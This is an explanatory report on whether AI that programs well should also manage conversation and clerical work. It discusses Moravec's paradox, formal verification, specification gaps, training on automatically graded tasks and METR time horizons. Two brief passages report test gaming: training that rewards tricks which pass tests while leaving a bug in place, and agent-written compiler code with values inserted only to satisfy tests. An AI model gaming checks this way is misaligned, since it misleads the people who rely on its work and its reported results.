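# Whether AI that can write software should be expected to handle easier tasks, such as talking to users, at the same time

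## Why the order in which AI skills arrive is in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not gain all their skills at once, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which will come first. Software is the usual test case, because AI has advanced so fast at writing it and because most people find programming hard. Suppose that an AI could write any program and verify it too, meaning that it could show that the program does what it should. Suppose also that the same AI could not answer a question from a customer who uses the program, and could not do the job of the clerk who sits in front of it all day entering orders. The combination sounds absurd. Answering questions and entering orders look like much easier work than programming, so an AI that has mastered the harder thing ought to manage the easier ones already, or very soon after. (What "any program" means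 is itself unclear, since somebody has to say what each program must do.)

The AI in such discussions is nearly always a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and a command of language. They then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the developers adjust it towards those that earn a reward. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code passes its tests. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and act again with little supervision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these stages in the *International AI Safety Report*,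 a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

There are four common reasons for expecting the skills to arrive together. One is that almost anyone who can program can also hold a conversation. Metz (2026) reported in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has observed that knowledge and problem-solving ability in the human brain are closely correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy was contrasting people with AI, but most people have the human pattern in mind when they meet a machine that programs well.

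Another reason is that a customer-service system is a program, so an AI that can write any program could write that one. Roitblat argues in *AI to replace programmers?* that if a model could really replace coders, a manager could paste in a list of everything a software developer does, including supervising programmers and training users, and the model would produce an application that did it all. Roitblat doubts that this will happen soon. A third reason is that one model learns from text of every kind, so whatever makes it better at code should also make it better at letters and forms. The last reason is that most AI research involves a lot of programming, and if AI takes that over, researchers may add the missing skills so quickly that any gap hardly matters.

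These claims still need to be tested. But the imaginary programmer who cannot talk seems surprising because we rank tasks by how hard people find them, and there is an old reason to distrust that ranking when a machine does the tasks.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

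The observation came out of a disappointment that Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot*. By the early 1970s researchers had programs that proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. Groups at MIT and Stanford then attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Years later, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could have offered only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement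 and common sense.

His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Nobody admires these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, but until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

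Moravec later applied the same idea to clerks. *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) described paperwork as handling a few symbols on a blank field, which is tiring mainly because the clerk must suppress everything else the brain is doing, such as hearing noise down the hall, worrying about family and feeling the chair. A machine has nothing to suppress, so on this account the clerk's written procedure should be among the first things automated, the reverse of what happens in the hypothetical. The account gives less reason to expect early automation of the parts of the job that nobody wrote down, which can require common sense. Moravec's example of a program without common sense was a medical diagnosis system that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

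In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) tried to turn the observation into a forecasting rule. Erdil argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone cannot explain how hard it is for computers, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would fill some 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes. Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have written our skills into the genome. It can only have shaped the brain's layout and its methods of learning, and each person learns the rest.

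If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, and a person lives about a billion seconds before the age of 30, then growing up takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Training a leading AI system already takes at least that many, and uses far more data than any person sees. Where people still do better, the brain must therefore be using better algorithms. Evolution would have refined those algorithms most for abilities that were both ancient and decisive for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. It would have refined language less, because language is recent and a gifted communicator gains little among companions who communicate badly.

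Erdil also explains why this order seems backwards. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed ordinary ones. Walking looks easy because evolution has brought nearly everyone close to the same high level, while mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore treats a wide gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, as a sign that AI will automate a task early. On these grounds he expected software engineering, the abstract parts of research, novels and digital art to be among the first work automated, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to come later. He gave a shorter version of the rule the following year in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), writing that AI should first reach human level where it has the larger advantage in data and the smaller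 handicap in algorithms.

Erdil calls this evolutionary explanation speculative. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect an AI that can program but cannot talk. Talking to customers is language work, and AI has plenty of written language to learn from, so this skill should arrive at about the same time as programming or earlier. If customer service does lag behind, the cause must be something other than evolution's long refinement of vision and movement. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, extends Moravec's paradox to practical skills such as agency and common sense, which fits customer service better. But if people can extend the paradox to whatever AI currently does badly, it is not much use for forecasting.

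Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, goes further and argues that the paradox was never a finding. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it by taking a sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting the results. Researchers instead draw their examples from the tasks that interest them. Few researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, or in tasks that are too hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting stock prices. Leaving out these two large groups produces a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists across tasks in general.

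An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes the same objection but concludes only that what is hard for people and what is hard for computers are not aligned. One reader replied that difficulty has many scales, and that the range from easy to very hard for humans is narrow on each of them. For example, a person can work with three symbols in their head but not thirty, while the two tasks are practically the same for a computer. So at any given time, a machine will tend to be far above the human range on one scale and far below it on another.

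Doubt about joint arrival requires only the milder conclusion, that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. If so, an AI that can program may still be unable to answer the phone, even though people find programming harder. Moravec's defenders and critics agree on this but disagree about whether anything else can predict the order. Erdil thinks that evolutionary history and the supply of data can. Narayanan doubts that "reasoning" is even one skill, and suspects that much depends on whether a machine can get quick and accurate feedback on its attempts, as it can in chess but not in law. He also notes that computer vision used to be a standard illustration of the paradox. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, once researchers ran deep learning on graphics chips. Most of the ideas involved dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

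### The jagged frontier

A 2023 experiment found that AI's abilities are also uneven within ordinary office work, which is closer to customer service than robots or chess are. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) proposed that these abilities form a "jagged technological frontier", a term still in use. It means that when two tasks seem about equally difficult, AI may be able to do one but not the other. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. Everyone first did a task unaided, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some instruction in how to use it.

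About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and received higher marks from human graders. The later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports average marks, on a ten-point scale, of 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with it and 5.86 with AI and instruction, a gain of about 32% overall (the working paper had put it above 40%).

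The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had also received instruction. The AI users' recommendations scored higher for coherence, even when they were wrong.

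The experiment measured people working with AI rather than AI alone, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The researchers had also tested and revised the brand task beforehand until GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result does not show how common such tasks are. The experiment still shows that the frontier can run between two pieces of desk work that the same consultants might do in the same week. Moravec's explanation does not account for this, because neither task demands much of the eyes or limbs.

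By February 2026 the models were far stronger, but Bengio and colleagues still called their capabilities "jagged". Leading systems wrote code and answered expert-level science questions, yet had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error during a long task. A pop-up advertisement could cause an entire web task to fail. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia, a difference that would matter to a company with customers in both countries.

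However, most experts agreed that AI could hold a fluent conversation as well as program. The models that program also talk, so no real system fits the hypothetical in its pure form. It is still unclear whether they talk, and do the clerk's work, as well as they program. Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. Metz noted in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone.

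### Three thresholds of arrival

Comparing when AI acquires different skills requires a common standard. In this report, a skill arrives on the date when AI first meets a stated threshold on a task, and the lag between two skills is the time between their arrivals at the same threshold. Three thresholds are useful, and one example illustrates them all. A customer writes to her electricity company to ask why her bill has doubled.

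The lowest threshold for saying AI can do a task is that some system has done it once. For example, a system might have looked up a customer's account, found that the company had estimated a meter reading, and told the customer so. A successful demonstration shows only that AI has met this threshold.

The next is that AI does the task reliably, to a competent worker's standard. The system has to get such letters right about as often as a good member of staff would, including the muddled and angry ones, and has to recognise the cases that the records cannot settle. This can be much harder than doing the task once. In the software tests that Bengio and colleagues report, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person a little over two hours, but four times in five only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since, and by late 2026 the strongest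 often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Succeeding often is still not enough to match a competent worker. A clerk who answered 200 letters a day and got four in five right would send out 40 wrong answers a day.

The highest threshold is replacing a worker, when the company lets the system answer the letters and no longer employs anyone to do it. At this point the task is no longer the right unit to judge by. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay by one of the programmers behind Google Docs, argues that people learn things in one part of a job that change how they do the next. Radiologists, in the essay's example, spend less time reading images than on other activities, such as talking to patients and colleagues. Similarly, a clerk who has answered thirty letters about doubled bills may notice that they all come from one district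 and report it. Cost, law and trust also cause delays. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that policymakers are only now reacting to their arrival. The order can also reverse, since a company may decide that a cheap system is good enough even if it is worse than a competent clerk.

A comparison of when AI acquires two skills has to use the same threshold for both, such as a first demonstration or the loss of jobs. Comparing one program written by AI with a call centre that still employs people will make conversation seem to lag programming by years. Part of that gap is the delay between a first demonstration and job losses, which would occur in programming too.

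## Programs proved correct, and who says what they should do

Comparing programming with conversation also requires deciding what counts as being able to write any program. This could mean three different abilities, depending on what the AI is given. If it is given a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, it has to write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. If it is given a set of tests or an existing program, it has to write a program that passes the tests or behaves like the existing one. If it is given only a customer with a problem, it has to find out what she wants and then deliver it.

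An AI that can do the whole job for a customer must be able to communicate, because the job includes asking her questions and understanding her replies. If it is instead given specifications written as formulas, it can produce code and proofs without any conversation or English. If it works from tests or an existing program, it needs to ask only about what these leave out. An AI could therefore do a programmer's work without being able to talk only if somebody else had already settled what each program should do.

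### Specification, code, proof and checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The specification states, in a formal language, which inputs the program accepts and what must be true of its output. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code gives a correct output for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. A small program called the checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step fails. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "vericoding" for having a language model write both the code and the proof from a specification.

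A specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers needs two clauses. The obvious one is that the output must be in order, so that out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j. The other is that every number must occur in the output exactly as often as it does in the input. Without this second clause, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof would be very short, and the checker would accept it. Together, the two clauses leave only one correct output for each list.

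They still do not require the program to be fast. It could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers might take 2.4 quintillion tries. *P³* (2026), a study of AI agents writing verified code, notes that the agents sometimes met the specifications in two benchmarks with programs whose running time grows exponentially, because the benchmarks set no limit on running time.

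Some mistakes in a formal statement are easier to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof language Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon get stuck, because a false statement has no proof. The mistake in the sorting specification gives no such warning, because the proof succeeds.

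### Wrong steps that cost only time

Until recently, proving ordinary software correct was far too much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day's work per line of code.

Eric Drexler's *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* explains why AI could bring this cost down. When an AI takes a wrong step in a proof, the checker rejects it and the AI tries another. Poor choices therefore lengthen the search but cause no errors in the finished program, and the search gets shorter as the AI learns to choose better. Drexler compares this to learning the board game Go with unlimited freedom to take back moves. Because the criterion for success is exact, it can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and every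 accepted program and proof is a reliable example for training the next model. Customer service has no equivalent checker, so a customer may act on an AI's wrong answer before anyone notices the mistake.

Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would soon make formal verification vastly cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. He was not worried about models inventing nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it. He thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, though in July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. He expected the difficulty to move to the specification, because someone has to know whether the properties proved are the ones that matter.

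Later scores support the part of his forecast about proofs. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tried ready-made models on them, usually allowing five attempts and returning the error messages after each. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to construct it.

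By May 2026 the Lean tasks had become much easier for AI. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of these specifications as an agent that could search Lean's mathematical library and call the model up to 50 times per task. The agent solved 95.0% of them. Much of the improvement came from the agent setup, since the leading American models had hardly improved under the older procedure when they answered without extended reasoning. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, reached 92.7% on a set of 782 Dafny verification problems. They also found that passing the verifier is different from passing tests when the program runs, as the sorting example would suggest.

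Most of these tasks involve a single function, and Bursuc and colleagues estimated that typical solutions need fewer than 100 lines of code. For programs this small, the AI does not seem to need an explanation of what the program is for. Some of their tasks came with a plain English description, and giving it to the models along with the formal specification did not significantly improve the results.

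AI has also produced much longer proofs, though of mathematical theorems. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. An earlier arrangement had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they needed a shared plan of which theorems depended on which to keep working together. People occasionally commented on priorities, but according to Anthropic the only Lean they wrote was the single line stating the goal. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, on the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines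 of Lean and finding 34 noteworthy points where the published record needed correction or repair.

Each of these is a demonstration, the lowest of the thresholds, but they make it hard to argue that long proofs are beyond AI. Checking what the AI has proved can now take more human effort than getting the proof. For Fermat the check was easy, because the theorem's statement fits on one line and software confirmed that it matched the one in Lean's standard library. The statement of the classification depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. It also looks at 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did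 not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### Where specifications come from

According to Drexler, how much work people must do to specify a program depends on the kind of program. Some properties are desirable in almost any software, such as not crashing and not letting intruders tamper with data, and specifying these takes people almost no work. When AI replaces an existing system, the old behaviour supplies most of the requirements, so the work left for people may be small and informal. For new functions, people have to explore the options and choose among them, though AI can help.

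An AI can start with an existing program and its tests and end with a specification and a proof. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how Claude did this with the compression library zlib. Claude rewrote zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance, and the new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and decompressing it gives back the original. De Moura recommends a similar approach for other software. A person and an AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent.

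The theorem about zlib has the same kind of gap as the first sorting specification, since a program that left its data unchanged would also give back the original. The requirement that the output be properly compressed comes from the old tests. But an AI can pass tests without solving the general problem. De Moura says that a compiler written by Claude agents contained values put there simply to satisfy its tests. Proofs and tests can both miss whatever nobody thought to cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes setting an AI agent to attack the new zlib. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, and the two faults it did find lay outside what the proofs covered.

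When a medical clinic asks for a new booking system, old behaviour and universal preferences supply little of the specification. Suppose the AI assumes that no two patients may have the same doctor at the same time. A receptionist could explain that one doctor always sees new mothers and their babies together, as two patients, and that the staff deliberately double-book the first slot on Mondays because somebody always fails to turn up. Without learning this, the AI could prove that its system never double-books and still deliver something the clinic cannot use. The clinic also has to decide what happens to the day's appointments when a doctor is ill, and whether a patient's husband may cancel for her. The staff may disagree about these questions or never have thought about them, so there is no specification to meet until someone asks them.

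*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) defines a program as correct if it belongs to U, the set of programs that would satisfy the user. A computer cannot test whether a program belongs to U, because it has only the user's description in ordinary language. Somebody must first turn that description into a formal specification, which may allow programs the user would reject. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between informal requirements and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that closing it will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or merely more abundant.

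People can make mistakes even when specifying what a small function should do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in which the AI has to write the specification as well as the code and proof. They judged that 80 of the reference specifications, all written by people, were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 13 other problems, the description had a second reasonable reading. Where the specification was sound, the best agent completed up to 96.2% of the problems from start to finish.

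The same audit tested whether an AI could resolve the ambiguity by guessing. Over two runs, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 of the 80 problems with sound references, but it could prove one equivalent to the reference for only 61. The researchers then asked it to list all the admissible readings of the problems it had not yet matched. It offered up to four for each, which raised the number of matches to 65. Asking each problem's author one question might have produced more matches.

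*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, suggests that sometimes even a program's author does not know what it should do. When Galois asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients tend to reply that they have never considered the situation. When asked for their existing specification, they may produce two slides, or 7,000 pages of prose that the system does not follow. Galois also spent several years trying to specify the PDF document format, which has a published standard and many working readers. Those readers all repair faulty files in slightly different ways, and nobody could say whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. The resulting specification did not describe what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

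Galois concludes that verifying a system with a good specification is merely expensive, and that cheaper proofs would soon give us verified compilers and operating-system cores but then leave us stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want." Kleppmann is more hopeful, since writing a specification is much easier than writing the proof by hand, and he can imagine AI translating between formal and ordinary language. The two are mostly talking about different software, as a compiler has a fairly clean mathematical description and a clinic does not. Drexler proposes that AI systems discuss the choices with users, show them simulated behaviour and warn them about consequences they had overlooked. That may well work, but only if the AI is good at conversation, which is the skill in question.

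### Could it write the program that answers questions?

The argument that an AI able to write any program could also write a customer-service program now looks weaker than it did at first. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. For every exact specification, the AI can write a program that meets it.
2. Some possible program answers customers' questions well.
3. Therefore the AI can write that program.

The conclusion does not follow, because the AI would need a specification that only programs that answer users well could meet, and nobody has written one. When the woman asks her electricity company why her bill has doubled, the company could require a reply within a minute, in correct English, that reveals nothing about other customers. An AI could prove that its program meets these conditions even if the program sends "Thank you for your letter" to everyone. If the company also required the correct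 balance, the program could add it, and the woman would still not know why her bill had doubled. This is the same problem as with the empty list, except that no short second clause fixes it.

Examples could replace a specification if they showed which answers had worked. A company's archive contains its staff's replies to customers, but it often doesn't record whether the customer understood them, or whether she stopped writing because the problem was solved or because she gave up.

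The best reply is that nobody needs to specify what good conversation is, because nobody did so for the models that converse now. Their developers wrote training programs, and the models learned to converse by predicting the next word of text, which a computer can score exactly without a definition of good conversation. Given the same text and enough computers, a coding AI that could not talk could in principle train a model that could. It could then build an automatic grader for customer-service replies, collect examples, and train the model until its scores improved. The argument from "any program" is logically invalid, but AI companies already do what this version of it describes.

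*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave coding agents models that had learned only from raw text, and let the agents find data and choose training methods to improve them. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the benchmark's tests, compared with 51.1% for versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. However, agents did better than the human engineers on some narrow tasks with clear evaluation signals. These results date from March 2026, and agents were soon doing better. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reported consistent gains on the same benchmark from giving agents reusable procedures, based on past human experience, for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation.

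The scores will go out of date, but the experiment's design still matters to the argument. *PostTrainBench* supplied the tests and forbade the agents to change them, so the agents never had to decide what a good result would be, as an AI building its own customer-service model would. If that AI cannot tell a helpful answer from a merely polite one, its grader will reward both and training will produce more of both. Judging an answer may be easier than writing one, which gives the reply some force, but it still takes skill with language and people. Some of the judgments are also the company's to make, such as when a customer deserves a refund that the rules do not require.

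The AI would also need computers to train on, access to private records, and permission to test unfinished models on real customers, none of which programming can supply. It would have to wait for results too. If the company sends bills every three months, it may take that long to find out whether a customer understood the explanation of one bill or writes in again about the next.

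## Large software projects that tests can check

An AI writing a program can usually find out in seconds or minutes whether something worked, because a computer can run the program's tests quickly and at very little cost. Tests establish less than a proof does, but they are easier to provide. Whoever sets the task needs only a good set of examples of correct behaviour, which much working software already has. The most common explanation for AI's lead in coding is that programs can be checked this quickly and cheaply.

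### Training on work that a computer can grade

Developers call the training method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It needs checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can grade automatically, cheaply and fairly accurately. Suppose that an electricity company's billing program charges some customers twice for the same week, and that the developers have tests that fail because of this bug. In one common version of the method, training on this task goes as follows:

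1. The model receives the program and a description of the fault, and makes eight separate attempts to repair it.
2. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. Say that two attempts pass, so that the average reward is 0.25.
3. The training software subtracts the average from each reward. The two successes come out at +0.75 and the six failures at −0.25.
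4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model becomes more likely to do what it did in the successes and less likely to do what it did in the failures.

The cycle then repeats with many other tasks. Nobody has to show the model a correct repair, or even know one. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, which is zero, and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model already solves sometimes, or tests that give credit for partial progress. The method also reinforces anything that passes the tests, including a trick that leaves the bug in place.

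In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded that July, Wiblin says that the density of feedback in a field seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, similarly reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

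### Checks that the model can run for itself

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), written in early 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that when work is easy to check, the company can use the check to train the model, and the model can also use it while working. The model writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and runs them again, for days if necessary. It will still get confused and make bad decisions, but the tests expose many of these mistakes before they do lasting damage. Greenblatt says he had not properly allowed for this in his earlier forecasts.

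A model that repairs its mistakes can be much more likely to complete a long project. Suppose a project takes 500 steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the result. If the mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them, it succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Now suppose it catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The model still makes mistakes at the same rate, and to do as well without repairs, it would have to make a hundredth as many.

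But the tests have to be good. The chance of success over 500 steps is still only 8% if they catch half the mistakes, and 61% if they catch 90%. With no repairs, the model can finish a 69-step project half the time. That length grows to about 6,900 steps if the model repairs 99% of its mistakes, and doubles if it repairs 99.5%. This is roughly why Greenblatt expects progress on such projects to speed up. A model that could notice and recover from every mistake could work on a project of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of project length should be easier than the one before.

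Real mistakes are not independent. If the model misunderstands how the company charges for electricity at night, it may write the wrong code and then write tests that contain the same error. Having several AIs write separate sets of tests, as Greenblatt suggests, would help, though the AIs might all misread the same ambiguous sentence.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three classes according to how someone can check them:

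- **Tasks the model can check for itself, easily and cheaply.** Rebuilding an existing program is one, since the model can compare its own version's output with the original's.
- **Tasks that developers can readily grade but the model cannot easily check.** An electricity company could grade a model's forecasts of demand against its records of past winters, for example, but the model cannot look up the answer while it is making the forecast.
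- **Tasks that are harder for anyone to check**, such as advising the company on whether to build another power station.

His impression is that AI's performance falls much more when the model can no longer check its own work than it does when developers can't grade that work either. If so, a company that finds a way to grade some new kind of work should expect a smaller gain than AI has made in coding, unless the model can use the same test while it works.

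He adds that tasks differ in how much small improvements can achieve. Much software consists of many separate pieces, which a model can build and fix one at a time. Software that runs on many machines at once, or depends on a clever algorithm, is harder to build this way because somebody has to think of a good overall design.

### Measuring a task by how long people take

Researchers usually measure the size of project that AI can manage by how long it would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time.

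METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the results. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that took one person an hour and another person four hours would count as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

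P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. It is always shorter than h, and would be a quarter of h if b were 1. Both horizons measure how long a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster.

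*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its review of the study, emptysqua.re lists horizons of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, after adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. An earlier forum post, *METR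 Time Horizons*, noted the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. The post's reasoning was that once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets, they could no longer increase that share so fast.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The suite METR used for most of 2026 is particularly weak on long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In *I underestimated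 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November suite has more long tasks, but most of its human times are estimates.

Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

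The people in METR's comparison are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Wiblin suggests that someone who had worked on the same software for years might finish some of these tasks in a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate is also an average, and the chance of success can differ widely from task to task. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks near the limit of its ability, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes had struck at random, as in the arithmetic above, it would have had some chance of success on every task. Some tasks evidently require something that the model lacks, so trying them again will not help.

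### Months of work with little supervision

Greenblatt claims that METR's figures greatly understate what AI can do when it can check its own work and needs no new ideas. As of March 1, 2026, he tentatively put the 50% horizon on such software tasks between a month and several years, if the AI could spend about what a person would cost. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about 4 times. Twenty times the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range.

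Part of his evidence was a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. A C compiler translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. He also ran his own trials on two pieces of software that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to aim for and which measurements to use, then left the AI to work, occasionally reminding it to keep going or tidy its code. On each project it did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

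Neither project was finished, and Greenblatt does not say what they were, so nobody else can judge them. His estimates are also for the length of task that AI can complete half the time. He expected that length to be years to decades at the end of 2026, but thought the length AI could complete 90% of the time would be much shorter, only hours or days.

Epoch AI and METR have since tested something similar in public. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The model can run the original program, which serves as the specification, any number of times, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. The 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and analysing genetic data.

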